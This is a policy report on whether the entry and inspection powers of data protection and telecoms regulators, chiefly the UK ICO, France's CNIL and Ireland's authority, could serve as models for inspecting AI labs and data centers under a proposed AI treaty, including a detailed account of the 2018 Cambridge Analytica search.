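# Entry and inspection powers of data protection and telecoms regulators as models for inspecting AI labs and data centers

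## Powers of entry and what an AI treaty inspection would require

A power of entry is an official's legal right to enter premises without the occupier's free consent. Food inspectors, tax officers and factory inspectors have long held such powers, and data protection and telecoms regulators now hold them too. Depending on the country, the regulators' staff may enter an office or server room, copy files, take equipment away, or have an engineer show them how a running system behaves.

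Several researchers have proposed that states sign a treaty on advanced AI and let international inspectors check compliance. The inspectors would visit AI labs, meaning the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models, and data centers, which house the chips used to train and run them. A treaty binds states, but most of these buildings belong to private firms. In Britain, for example, a treaty gives nobody a right to enter a building until Parliament passes a law granting it. The powers of data protection and telecoms regulators are an obvious model for such laws, because these regulators already inspect private firms over what their computers do.

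### How entry differs from other ways of checking

When an official only requests documents, the firm's own staff decide which files to hand over, and the official cannot see what they left out. A penalty for false answers helps only if someone discovers that an answer was false.

An audit goes further, with auditors checking a firm's practices against a standard. They usually come on agreed dates, often with the firm's consent, and may spend days on site. Some regulators can impose an audit. Under UK data protection and telecoms security law, they do this with an assessment notice, a written order requiring a firm to submit to a compliance check, which may include entry. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can issue an equivalent order, called an audit notice, under the Online Safety Act 2023.

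A regulator's inspection has a different legal basis from a police search. Police usually search because they have grounds to suspect a crime and want evidence for a prosecution. Many regulators may carry out suspicion-free inspections, which do not require grounds to think anyone has broken a rule. A hygiene inspector, for example, can inspect a kitchen without believing that it is dirty. Treaty inspectors would also usually have no grounds for suspicion, since most of the sites they visited would presumably be complying.

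### From request to court challenge

In practice, regulators tend to enter premises late in the process. A regulator normally begins with an informal request, which many firms answer. If the answer is poor, the regulator serves a notice, which is a formal order to produce information or admit officials on a given date, with a penalty for disobedience. The firm may comply, appeal or refuse. If it refuses, or if a warning would give someone time to wipe the disks, the regulator asks a court for a warrant, which is a judge's or magistrate's written authority to enter named premises and do specified things there. Officials then enter, by force if the law allows it, and inspect, copy or seize what the warrant covers. Afterwards, the firm can ask a court to quash the warrant or return its property.

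Countries differ on whether a court reviews an inspection before officials enter or only afterward. Where the law provides only for later review, the agency enters on its own authority and the firm has to sue to challenge the inspection. In the US, a judge can issue an administrative warrant for a regulatory inspection if the agency chose the site by neutral criteria, such as a random draw, even if nobody suspects a crime.

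Regulators generally owe firms confidentiality, so they need a statutory provision, called a disclosure gateway, to share inspection findings with other bodies, including those abroad. Without one, a national official could carry out a treaty inspection but be barred from telling any foreign government what it found.

### Treaty talks in late 2026

No treaty sends inspectors into AI labs or data centers, so every transfer of these powers to AI is a proposal. The United States and China have reached only a few limited understandings on AI. In September 2026 they set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official wording from both governments commits them to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to open a communication channel for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews,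 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*), neither of which requires anyone to enter a building. In November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Most of the institutions and procedures in the treaty proposals, and some of the terms, come from nuclear and chemical arms control. The inspectorate is the international body that would carry out inspections. In each country it deals with a national authority, the domestic body that arranges access and enforces treaty duties. A declared site is a data center or lab that a state has reported under the treaty. Routine inspections are scheduled or randomly selected visits to declared sites. A challenge inspection is a visit to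 any site, declared or not, that another state demands because it suspects a violation. Chemical weapons inspectors already work under similar rules.

### The proposals

The most detailed text is the article-by-article draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to halt progress for a long time toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its limits apply to training, the process by which a model learns from data, and are set in floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be allowed without approval.

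This draft would cover even small groups of chips. Any linked group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be housed at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues support this threshold by calculating that 16 H100s, at half their rated speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would therefore have reason to enter giant campuses and also any building with three eight-chip servers, which could be a university department. States would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days.

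Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set the bar far higher, at thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Far fewer buildings would qualify. They divide the job into checking that a state's declarations about its computing are true and checking that it has declared everything. For this they propose six layers of verification, each meant to work even if the others fail:

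- security features inside the chips
- taps on the data that passes between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Site inspections are not on the list. Baker and colleagues class them as a supplement because a determined state could evade them by putting a data center underwater or spreading its training over many small sites. That ranking somewhat understates how much the scheme depends on entry, since people have to go in to fit the taps and sensors and return to check a random sample of the sealed enclosures for tampering.

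Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often substitute for immature technology. They judged that inspectors could be counting chips within a year, while chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away. Physical inspection was still ahead in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 mechanisms by readiness. Of the six that serve verification, Ansari rated only physical inspection as deployable now.

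Ansari also cites a more pessimistic assessment by Brundage and colleagues, who describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits, hardware checks, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, and they consider it not yet technically or organizationally feasible. The two ratings are compatible because counting chips takes staff and permission, while convincing a hostile government that the same chips did nothing forbidden last month is much harder. A treaty between rivals would need something close to that.

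*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing international inspections in stages. National regulators would audit domestic data centers, and an international agency would later try out its own inspections. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to admit inspectors.

### What inspectors would do at a data center

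In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) set out inspection steps for US export controls and expect that the same methods could serve an AI agreement. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the people who will guide the inspectors. On site, inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the inventory.

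Inspectors can check chips efficiently by sampling them at random. If one chip in twenty is missing or fake, a random draw of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the bad ones (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This figure holds only if the inspectors choose the sample, since the company could leave out the bad chips.

Inspectors also need to check more than labels. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check their guides' credentials, examine the stickers and physically probe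 equipment to confirm that it works. A law that lets officials "view" equipment may not allow such checks. Officials also cannot demand records that nobody has to keep, and US export rules do not require most holders of these chips to maintain inventory logs.

Cameras and seals are used to monitor sites between visits. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, and share control of the gates used to move equipment in and out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place, by its own figures. This kind of monitoring needs its own legal basis, because a power to enter a site for a day does not include a power to leave a camera there for a year.

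Baker and colleagues would also adopt the IAEA practice of looking for hidden rooms. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design, partly during construction, while the walls are still open. A statute that lets officials enter only where a firm already processes data would admit them too late for the checks during construction.

The job logs are the hardest part. Operators would keep a register of what their chips did, and inspectors would try to account for the total. Over 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If verified jobs account for 97 percent of that, the remaining 216,000 chip-hours, at half the chips' rated speed, are enough for roughly 4 × 10²³ operations. That is below the level the draft treaty bans but about 40 times the level at which a training run needs approval. A 3 percent gap in the accounts can therefore hide a run that needed approval.

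To check whether a log is accurate, inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded jobs in a separate data center that both sides trust. They would need the code, the data and often the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that a thief would most want. Scher and Thiergart think governments may come to guard this material as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. They also suggest less intrusive options. Without seeing any code, inspectors could check that the cabling between groups of, say, 128 chips is too slow for large-scale training but fast enough for answering users' text queries. Or they could read the code once, record the pattern of power use that goes with it, and then monitor only power use.

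Scher and colleagues want inspection to be continuous. Under Article VII of their draft, states would accept permanent on-site verification at declared clusters, and chips would have to stay off where the inspectorate could not get enough assurance. They cite US precedents. The nuclear regulator posts two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate unless federal inspectors are there. These are good precedents for stationing inspectors on site, but they come from industries in which a firm needs the government's permission to run the plant, whereas most data centers need no such permission to run AI.

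### What inspectors would do at a lab

Inspections of a lab would focus on the model and the people who make it. Before any training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, the state would report the full training code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check in person at the training facility that the code uses only approved techniques. Both would have to agree in writing before training could begin.

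The draft forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building. But it also requires the state to give the inspectorate checkpoints (saved copies of the model in training) on request, so the most valuable file on the premises can still leave.

Inspectors would also want to run tests, for example to see whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest running these on small, jointly guarded clusters. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the results, and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the room, ideally only a pass or a fail. The law would need to let inspectors put their own questions to a working model, because watching the company's engineers give a demonstration provides much weaker evidence.

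Interviews are useful to inspectors because it is hard to get a large group of people to lie consistently. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. They concede that interviews will become less effective as AI takes over engineers' work and fewer people know what a lab is doing. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and an observer from the researcher's home state could sit in to prevent misconduct. The observer would protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but would also make it harder to admit anything that would embarrass the home government. The two countries would also place auditors permanently inside selected high-risk organizations.

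### Visits to suspected sites

Challenge inspections put the most strain on domestic law. Under the draft, a party with credible information about dangerous work can request one, and the state concerned must open the site within 24 hours of a call from the treaty's Executive Council. In the meantime, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the requesting state and the inspected state must approve the team, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

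The Council decides by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto a challenge inspection on its own territory, which is where the other would most want one. Other countries could not, so they would have to meet the 24-hour deadline. If the owner of the building refused entry, the national authority would have to get a warrant from a judge and assemble a team in that time.

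Confidentiality is also weak. Inspectors may pass to the Council only information relevant to the treaty, but a separate clause obliges the inspectorate to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A company in a third country might reasonably doubt that its information would stay confidential.

### Eight questions to ask of any law

These tasks suggest eight questions for any statute that someone offers as a model.

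1. What triggers entry? Routine visits need a law that accepts a schedule or a random draw as reason enough. A challenge inspection begins with another state's suspicion, and that state may have learned of the site from a spy and refuse to show a judge its evidence.

2. How much notice does the occupier get? Thousands of chips are slow to move, so a few days' warning does limited harm to a count. Deleting a log takes minutes.

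3. Which premises does the power cover? Labs often rent computing in buildings that other companies own. A power over the lab's own offices would miss the machines, and a power over working data centers would miss the building site.

4. What access do officials get to running systems? They might have to make do with a demonstration, or be free to enter their own queries. Fitting a sensor or a camera and leaving it there is a further step, and needs its own authority.

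5. What may they copy or take? For an AI lab the answer has to deal with model weights by name or by clear implication. It also has to come with a disclosure gateway, or the findings stay at home.

6. What does the court decide? Some judges check only that the statutory conditions hold, while others weigh whether the visit is necessary at all. Timing matters as much, since a full hearing before entry would use up the 24 hours.

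7. Who may enter? Statutes typically name the regulator's own officers and perhaps experts who accompany them. A treaty team would consist largely of foreigners, some of them from a rival power, and the host state would want its own people beside them throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

8. Which sites are exempt? Scher and colleagues allow lighter physical access and more automated checks at sites that matter to national security, and admit that unequal treatment may look unfair. Domestic laws often leave military and intelligence premises out altogether, and a government that meant to cheat would probably put its chips there.

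## The UK Information Commissioner and the search of Cambridge Analytica

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, formally the Information Commission since 30 September 2026) enforces data protection law in the UK. Most of its inspection powers come from the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which regulates what organizations do with information about identifiable people. The Act places duties on controllers, which decide how and why to use personal data, and on processors, which handle it for them. An AI lab that trains models on text from the web is very likely a controller, because that text contains many names. A landlord that supplies only floor space and electricity for someone else's servers may be neither a controller nor a processor.

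The ICO can use these powers only to check compliance with data protection law, so it could not enter a building to count chips. A law on AI inspections would have to define what inspectors may check, but it could use the same procedure.

### Written demands for information

The mildest compulsory step is an information notice. Under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the ICO can require a controller or processor to supply any information it reasonably needs for its work, even if it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. It can also demand information from anyone else, such as a supplier, but generally only to investigate a suspected breach or offense. Since August 2025, the ICO has been able to demand documents as well as information, according to the commencement table in Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*.

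Recipients normally have at least 28 days to answer a notice, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the ICO's draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025). An appeal suspends the duty to answer unless the notice is urgent. Lying in the reply or destroying the requested information is a crime. The ICO can fine those who ignore a notice up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of global turnover. The legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs points out that this maximum applies even to private individuals.

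The first dispute over such a notice to reach the Upper Tribunal, a senior appeal court, involved the political party UKIP. According to Panopticon's *UKIP, the ICO and Information Notices* (2019), the party answered each of the ICO's questions in anything from a few words to four lines. The ICO then served a notice, which UKIP appealed as vague and unnecessary, losing at first instance.

### Assessment notices

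Section 146 lets the ICO serve an assessment notice on a controller or processor. The notice lists what the company must do, which can include:

- letting officials into specified premises
- directing them to documents and equipment of a specified description
- helping them view information on the company's machines, and giving them copies
- explaining what they find
- letting them observe the processing of personal data on the premises
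- making staff available for interview, if the staff are willing

Officials may inspect the equipment that the company directs them to, so the company could show them dummy servers like those US prosecutors described in the Super Micro case. Concealing or falsifying material is a crime, but officials have to notice it first. The right to observe processing would cover an AI training run on web text full of personal details, but perhaps not one on mathematics problems or computer code.

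The notice comes in three versions, which differ in speed and in whether the ICO must suspect something.

| Version | Suspicion needed? | Earliest the company must comply | Does an appeal suspend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | When the 28-day appeal period ends | Yes |
| Urgent | No | After 7 days | No |
| Urgent, with a suspected breach or offense | Yes | No minimum, but homes are excluded | No |

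The last version allows inspection without warning. The ICO plans for officials to arrive at a reasonable hour, and they may wait a reasonable time for a lawyer if the company has none on site. They expect staff to open locked doors and provide passwords, but an assessment notice does not entitle them to use force. If the company refuses entry, the ICO can fine it or ask a judge for a warrant.

An appeal against an ordinary notice can take years. On 1 February 2019, the ICO served notices on Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit campaign group, and Eldon, an insurer. Both companies appealed to the First-tier Tribunal (2020), which dismissed the appeals, and then to the Upper Tribunal. In a letter to Parliament in October 2020, the ICO (2020) still hoped to complete the audits once the litigation and pandemic restrictions allowed. The Upper Tribunal gave the final ruling, *Leave.EU and Eldon v Information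 Commissioner* (2021), two years and a week after the ICO served the notices.

The tribunals were, however, reluctant to second-guess the ICO. According to Post's *ICO procedural errors in handling Eldon/Leave EU investigation exposed*, the ICO's barrister admitted during the litigation that the lack of documents behind the assessment notices fell "well below" what was expected. The tribunals still upheld the notices. Wiggin, a law firm, reports that the Upper Tribunal dismissed the companies' proportionality argument as a thinly disguised attempt to reargue the merits. The case did not test a purely routine inspection, though, because the ICO had fined both companies on the day it issued the notices.

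### Two routes to a warrant

Schedule 15 to the *Data Protection Act 2018* allows a judge to issue two kinds of warrant, both based on evidence that the ICO gives on oath.

Under paragraph 1, the judge must find reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or an offense, and to suspect that evidence of it is on the premises or that someone could view it using equipment there. The premises can belong to anyone. Under paragraph 2, the judge need only find that a controller or processor failed to do something an assessment notice required, but the warrant covers only premises specified in the notice.

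Paragraph 2 therefore provides a route to a warrant that does not require suspicion. The ICO can serve an assessment notice on a company it does not suspect of wrongdoing, and if the company refuses to comply, the refusal is the ground for a warrant. The ICO's draft guidance confirms that it can serve a notice without first opening an investigation, and gives routine audits as one use of the notices. It also mentions checking similar processing at several companies for consistency, which is close to an inspection program. Nothing in section 146 would prevent the ICO from choosing companies at random.

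This route is slow, however. Before issuing either kind of warrant, the judge must normally be satisfied that:

- the ICO gave the occupier seven days' written notice demanding access
- the occupier unreasonably refused entry, or let officials in and then unreasonably obstructed them
- after the refusal, the occupier learned of the warrant application and had a chance to oppose it before the judge

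An assessment notice does not count as the seven days' notice, so the ICO must send a separate demand. If it waits for the company to disobey an ordinary assessment notice before sending the demand, at least five weeks pass before a hearing, even without an appeal. With a seven-day assessment notice, the minimum is two weeks. Schedule 15 does not appear to stop the ICO from sending the assessment notice and the demand on the same day, which would save a week in either case.

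A judge can waive all three conditions if meeting them would defeat the purpose of entry, or if the ICO needs access urgently. Officials can then arrive unannounced with a warrant that the occupier knew nothing about.

These rules also partly solve the problem of challenge inspections that rest on secret intelligence. To serve a notice with no minimum period, the ICO must state that it believes there are reasonable grounds for suspicion and indicate the suspected breach. If the company refuses entry, the judge under paragraph 2 needs proof of the refusal but does not have to see the evidence behind the suspicion. The company can still ask a court to set aside the claim of urgency. The judge also has discretion to refuse the warrant, and might well want to know more before issuing it.

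### What officials may do with a warrant

Officials with a warrant may use reasonable force and search the premises themselves. They may also operate and test any equipment used, or intended for use, in processing personal data, whereas an assessment notice only allows them to inspect and examine it. At an AI lab, they could therefore prompt a model themselves.

Officials with a warrant may seize relevant documents and other material and keep them for as long as necessary. They can also require anyone on the premises to explain what the officials find, or to copy information that equipment there can display, even if it is stored elsewhere. Officials searching an office in London could therefore demand the logs of a data center abroad if a computer in the office could open them, but they could not use the same warrant to enter the data center.

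Schedule 15 does not mention anything like model weights. A copy has to be legible or easy to make legible. A log would meet this requirement, but it is debatable whether a weights file of several hundred billion numbers would. Officials could presumably still seize a drive containing the file if it was relevant evidence.

A paragraph 1 warrant lets officials take material that could be evidence of the particular breach or offense they suspect. A paragraph 2 warrant requires no suspicion, yet it allows a wider search, because officials may take anything that could help them decide whether the company complies with data protection law in general. A treaty law that copied paragraph 2 would need to define the subject of the inspection narrowly.

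Both warrants expire after seven days, which is long enough to count chips or test a model but too short for continuous monitoring.

### Privilege, exemptions and confidentiality

ICO officials may not inspect or seize a client's communications with its lawyers about data protection law, or material prepared for litigation under it. This protection is narrower than legal privilege usually is in English law, because the ICO can demand legal advice on other subjects if it needs to. If privilege is disputed, officials can have the documents sealed and may ask an independent lawyer to review them. A treaty law modelled on these rules would protect a lab's legal advice about the treaty, but not its advice about other subjects such as export controls.

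The ICO cannot serve an assessment notice on a body that deals with security matters, such as the intelligence agency GCHQ. Section 26 of the Act also removes the notice and warrant powers where national security or defense requires it. A private company that holds secret material is not automatically exempt. In such cases the ICO promises to include staff with suitable security vetting, which would be a useful precedent for inspecting labs with military contracts.

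Another exemption covers personal data used for journalism, art, literature or academic work. The ICO normally cannot serve an assessment notice about such data, and a judge cannot issue a warrant until the ICO has formally determined that the exemption does not apply and any appeal has ended. A treaty law that copied the academic exemption would shield many university computing clusters from inspection.

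ICO officials who disclose confidential findings without lawful authority commit a crime. The exceptions include disclosures made with consent, for court proceedings, for the ICO's own functions, or where necessary in the public interest. An official who wanted to report to a foreign inspectorate would probably have to justify each disclosure as necessary in the public interest. A law implementing a treaty would need to authorize such disclosures explicitly.

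Section 119 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* is the nearest thing to a treaty power. It lets the ICO inspect personal data when the UK has an international obligation to do so. The ICO can operate and test equipment as part of the inspection, and must normally give written notice first. The section covers only personal data, but it shows that Parliament has been willing to tie a national regulator's inspection power to an international obligation.

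Only the regulator's members and staff may enter under an assessment notice, and only its officers and staff may enter under a warrant. Neither power extends to foreign inspectors.

### Compelled interviews and outside reports

Two further powers came into force on 5 February 2026. The first, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lets the ICO compel anyone who works or has ever worked for a controller or processor, including managers and contractors, to attend and answer questions. The ICO must normally wait until the 28-day appeal period ends, but in urgent cases it can require attendance after 24 hours. Knowingly or recklessly making a false statement is a crime.

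Interviewees can refuse to reveal evidence that would expose them to prosecution for most offenses outside the Data Protection Act. They must answer even if the answer would expose them to prosecution for most offenses under the Act, but prosecutors can use the answer only if the person later contradicts it in court. Under the draft guidance, interviewees may bring their own lawyer but should not bring one who also acts for the company. This rule would make it easier for an engineer to say something the employer would dislike.

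However, the Commissioner can issue interview notices only on suspicion and cannot use them to investigate the security bodies. An AI treaty that relied on routine interviews with researchers could not adopt this power unchanged.

The second power lets the ICO use an assessment notice to require a report by an outside expert, called an "approved person". The ICO doesn't need to suspect the company of wrongdoing. The company nominates the expert, usually within 28 days, and pays for the report. If the ICO finds the nominee unsuitable, it chooses someone else. The company must give the expert whatever help they reasonably require.

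This could give inspectors technical skills that a regulator lacks. The ICO lists expertise, independence, availability and cost among the factors it would consider, but not nationality. A specialist from an international inspectorate might therefore qualify in principle, though an official of a rival government would have difficulty being accepted as independent.

Kingsley Napley's *A new era of ICO investigation and enforcement* (2026), published a week after the powers took effect, lists generative AI among the ICO's areas of specific concern. The law firm gives no example of an AI company that has had to put people forward for interview or provide a report. This is weak evidence that none has, since the ICO does not usually announce the notices it serves.

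### Sixteen days in March 2018

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of a group of British and American companies that profiled voters for political campaigns. In 2014 one of them, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a company run by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. His quiz app collected the Facebook data of people who took the quiz and of their friends. In spring 2017 SCL assured Facebook that it had deleted the data. The ICO began investigating the group at about the same time.

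The letters that led to the search came out in a later lawsuit, *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix*, and the High Court judgment quotes them at length (Moulder, 2024). At the time of the search, the ICO was working under the Data Protection Act 1998.

On 7 March 2018 the ICO wrote to SCL Elections that it suspected an offense and would demand access to the company's London office at noon on 15 March. It wanted all correspondence with Kogan's company, everything SCL had obtained from that company and any data derived from this material. On 14 March SCL replied that it held no such data and offered to send the most relevant emails. The ICO accepted the offer and did not go to the office on 15 March. That day SCL told the ICO that the documents would take two weeks.

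The ICO was not satisfied and renewed its demand on 16 March, this time for noon on 21 March. That weekend the *Observer* and Channel 4 News published a whistleblower's allegations, and the case became a worldwide scandal.

On 19 March SCL's lawyers offered to hand over the documents within two days. The ICO answered that it had reason to suspect SCL still held Kogan's data, and gave the company until 6 p.m. to agree to the visit. That evening, while the lawyers were still working on a reply, Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, announced on Channel 4 News that she would apply for a warrant the next day. The announcement gave anyone at the company who wanted to delete material advance warning of a search.

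On 20 March the lawyers proposed an outside audit or, failing that, a visit with an agreed scope. The ICO rejected both. The lawyers also promised that the company would delete nothing, and complained that a television interview was not proper notice of a court application.

Finding a suitable judge then took days, according to ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018), a legal news bulletin. The hearing appears to have been adjourned partway through, and had to move to another courtroom because the recording equipment did not work. The judge issued the warrant at about 7 p.m. on Friday 23 March, and officials entered that night, sixteen days after the first demand and four days after the announcement on television.

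### What the ICO found

The ICO closed the investigation on 2 October 2020, two and a half years after the search. In her letter to Parliament, Denham listed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents. These figures cover everything the ICO reviewed, including material from sources other than the search.

The Information Commissioner described the result of the search as a digital "haystack". Some devices were encrypted or damaged, and the company had kept poor records of what it did with data. Her staff had to reconstruct how it had used the data from emails, contracts, invoices and samples of code.

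They concluded that the company had combined Kogan's data on about 30 million US voters with larger commercial databases, mostly using standard software. They found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum and no further evidence of Russian involvement. The evidence was unclear on whether the company still held Kogan's data, the question that had led to the search. Employees had run searches and scripts in 2016 and 2017 to delete it, but were later unsure how well this had worked. Denham reported finding what appeared to be excerpts of the data.

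The ICO had the servers but still could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, the company had used in a particular campaign. AI inspectors would face a similar problem if they seized storage drives without reliable logs. They would also have less time, since a cluster at the draft treaty's size threshold could complete a banned training run in six months less time than the ICO's analysis took.

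### The judgment on Alexander Nix

Cambridge Analytica's British companies went into administration, a form of insolvency, in May 2018. Companies linked to its main investors, the Mercer family, later sued its former chief executive, Alexander Nix. They argued, among other things, that he had breached his duties as a director by being uncooperative with the ICO, and that this had led to the highly publicized search.

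Moulder rejected that claim in December 2024. She wrote that there was "good reason to resist a wide ranging search with no clear limits". She noted that the demand of 7 March covered every communication between SCL and Kogan's company, and that Nix had acted on detailed legal advice. She thought press coverage had influenced the ICO's approach more than any lack of cooperation had. She did find that Nix had breached his duties in a different matter, his remarks to an undercover reporter about entrapment.

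The judgment concerns a director's duties, and Moulder did not rule on whether the warrant was valid. She had to decide whether Nix honestly believed he was acting in the company's interests and whether his choices were within a reasonable range. The judgment gives directors some protection if they hold out for clear limits on a search before a judge has issued a warrant, though it does not entitle anyone to defy one. The directors of an AI lab with valuable secrets would have strong reason to hold out in this way. Legislators could weaken the case for doing so by fixing in advance what treaty inspectors may look at, copy and take.

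### How the delay changed the law

The bill that became the 2018 Act was already before Parliament at the time of the search. That spring the government added to it assessment notices with no minimum notice period, court orders to enforce information notices, and the offense of destroying or falsifying evidence. The Act also let the ICO serve assessment notices on private companies in general. Under the 1998 Act, the ICO had no power to serve one on Cambridge Analytica, as SCL's barrister pointed out in an email on the night of Denham's interview.

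The conditions for a warrant hardly changed. The 1998 Act, too, normally required that the occupier had refused entry and had been given a chance to be heard, with exceptions for urgent cases and cases where warning the occupier would defeat the purpose of the search. The ICO could therefore have asked a judge for an unannounced search on 7 March. Much of the delay came from its decision to give notice and then negotiate.

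Today the Commissioner could serve a no-notice assessment notice on the first morning and, if the company refused entry, apply for an urgent warrant the same day. A judge would still have to approve the warrant, and in 2018 finding a judge took days. To meet the draft treaty's 24-hour deadline, a country would have to keep a judge on call.

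## European data protection authorities and the courts that limit them

Having a judge on call matters less in France and Ireland, where data protection officials normally enter business premises on their own authority and go to a judge only if they meet or expect resistance. Both countries' authorities work under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law from which Britain's data protection rules also derive.

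Article 58(1) of the GDPR gives every national authority in the EU the same list of investigative powers. Point (e) entitles an authority to all the personal data and other information it needs for its work. Point (f) entitles it to enter any premises of a controller or processor and access the data processing equipment there, in accordance with EU or national procedural law. Each country therefore decides how officials get in and whether a judge must approve first. A company that withholds access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

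These powers can extend to AI models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, through which the national authorities coordinate, issued an opinion on AI. According to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the CNIL, the French authority, the opinion confirmed that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data, because they can memorize it. An authority could then ask for the weights as well as the training files. A cluster that trains only on mathematics or computer code would probably fall outside these powers, as it would in Britain.

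### France: inspectors may enter unless the occupier objects

The CNIL's inspectors may enter any place where personal data is processed. They must arrive between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m., but may stay later. They usually come unannounced, according to the CNIL's *Charte des contrôles* (2020), a guide for the organizations it inspects. The power depends on what happens in a building, not on who owns it, so it covers hosting companies and their data centers. It would not cover a data center still under construction.

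The CNIL's president decides whom to inspect and does not need to suspect anyone. Complaints lead to more than 40 percent of inspections, according to the charter. Others follow themes the CNIL chooses each year. The four themes for 2025, which included mobile apps and the cybersecurity of local governments, accounted for about 30 percent of that year's inspections. A treaty's routine inspections could work in much the same way.

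A team normally includes at least a lawyer and an IT auditor. The inspectors interview staff, open programs and databases, and take copies. They can also use a workstation on the premises to copy data that a contractor stores elsewhere. The company may call a lawyer, but the inspectors do not have to wait for one to arrive. At the end of the visit, the person in charge of the site reads and signs a written record and can add comments.

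A company can invoke secrecy only for communications with its lawyers, journalists' sources and, under some conditions, medical information. Trade secrets are not exempt, so an AI lab could not withhold its training code as commercially sensitive if the inspectors needed it to check how the lab used personal data.

The person in charge of a private site can object to a CNIL visit, and the inspectors must tell them so when they arrive. If they object, the CNIL's president may ask a judge to authorize entry, and an implementing decree gives the judge 48 hours to decide. Blocking a visit that the judge has authorized is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to €15,000.

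An objection gives a dishonest company up to two days to delete files. The president can therefore go to the judge beforehand if the matter is urgent or serious, or if someone might destroy or hide documents. The occupier then gets no warning and cannot object. This procedure resembles the UK's unannounced warrants, except that a French judge can act on the seriousness of the facts alone.

France's CNIL must give the local prosecutor 24 hours' notice of every on-site visit (CNIL, 2020). That alone would use up the time the draft treaty allows for opening a suspected site. French legislators would have to shorten both the notice period and the time allowed for the judge's decision.

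The right to object became much more important in 2009, when the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled penalties against two companies, Inter Confort and Pro Decor, because the CNIL's inspectors had not told them they could refuse entry. The court reasoned that officials with such wide powers need either a judge's approval in advance or an occupier who knows of the right to refuse. Few companies seem to gain much from refusing, since the inspectors tend to return with a judge's order.

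Ministries, police stations, prisons and other state bodies cannot object to inspections. A treaty law could sensibly copy this rule for government laboratories, because a state that has accepted inspections has less reason to resist them than a private owner who never agreed to them. France does not apply the rule to its most sensitive files, though. The government can issue a decree exempting intelligence databases from inspection, and inspectors need the prime minister's clearance to examine files on defense or state security.

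The CNIL uses its power of entry often. Its annual report for 2025 counts 323 inspections:

- 165 on site
- 126 online
- 27 by written questionnaire
- 5 by summoning people to a hearing

That is about three site visits a week across the whole French economy. In an online inspection, officials work from their own offices and look at whatever the public can reach, under an assumed identity if necessary. They could question a chatbot this way without its developer knowing who was asking, but only if the developer had released it to the public.

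### Ireland: a warrant that does not require a suspected breach

Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* goes further than French law. Under section 130, an authorized officer may enter, at any reasonable time, any place where the officer has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity connected with processing personal data takes place or that someone keeps relevant records. The officer may search the place and inspect documents there.

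If officers expect resistance, they can apply to an Irish District Court judge for a search warrant under section 131. The judge needs sworn evidence of reasonable grounds to suspect that the place holds information the officer requires for the regulator's work, but does not have to find that anyone may have broken the law. An Irish judge can issue such a warrant at the start, while a British judge can issue one without suspicion of a breach only after a company has disobeyed an assessment notice.

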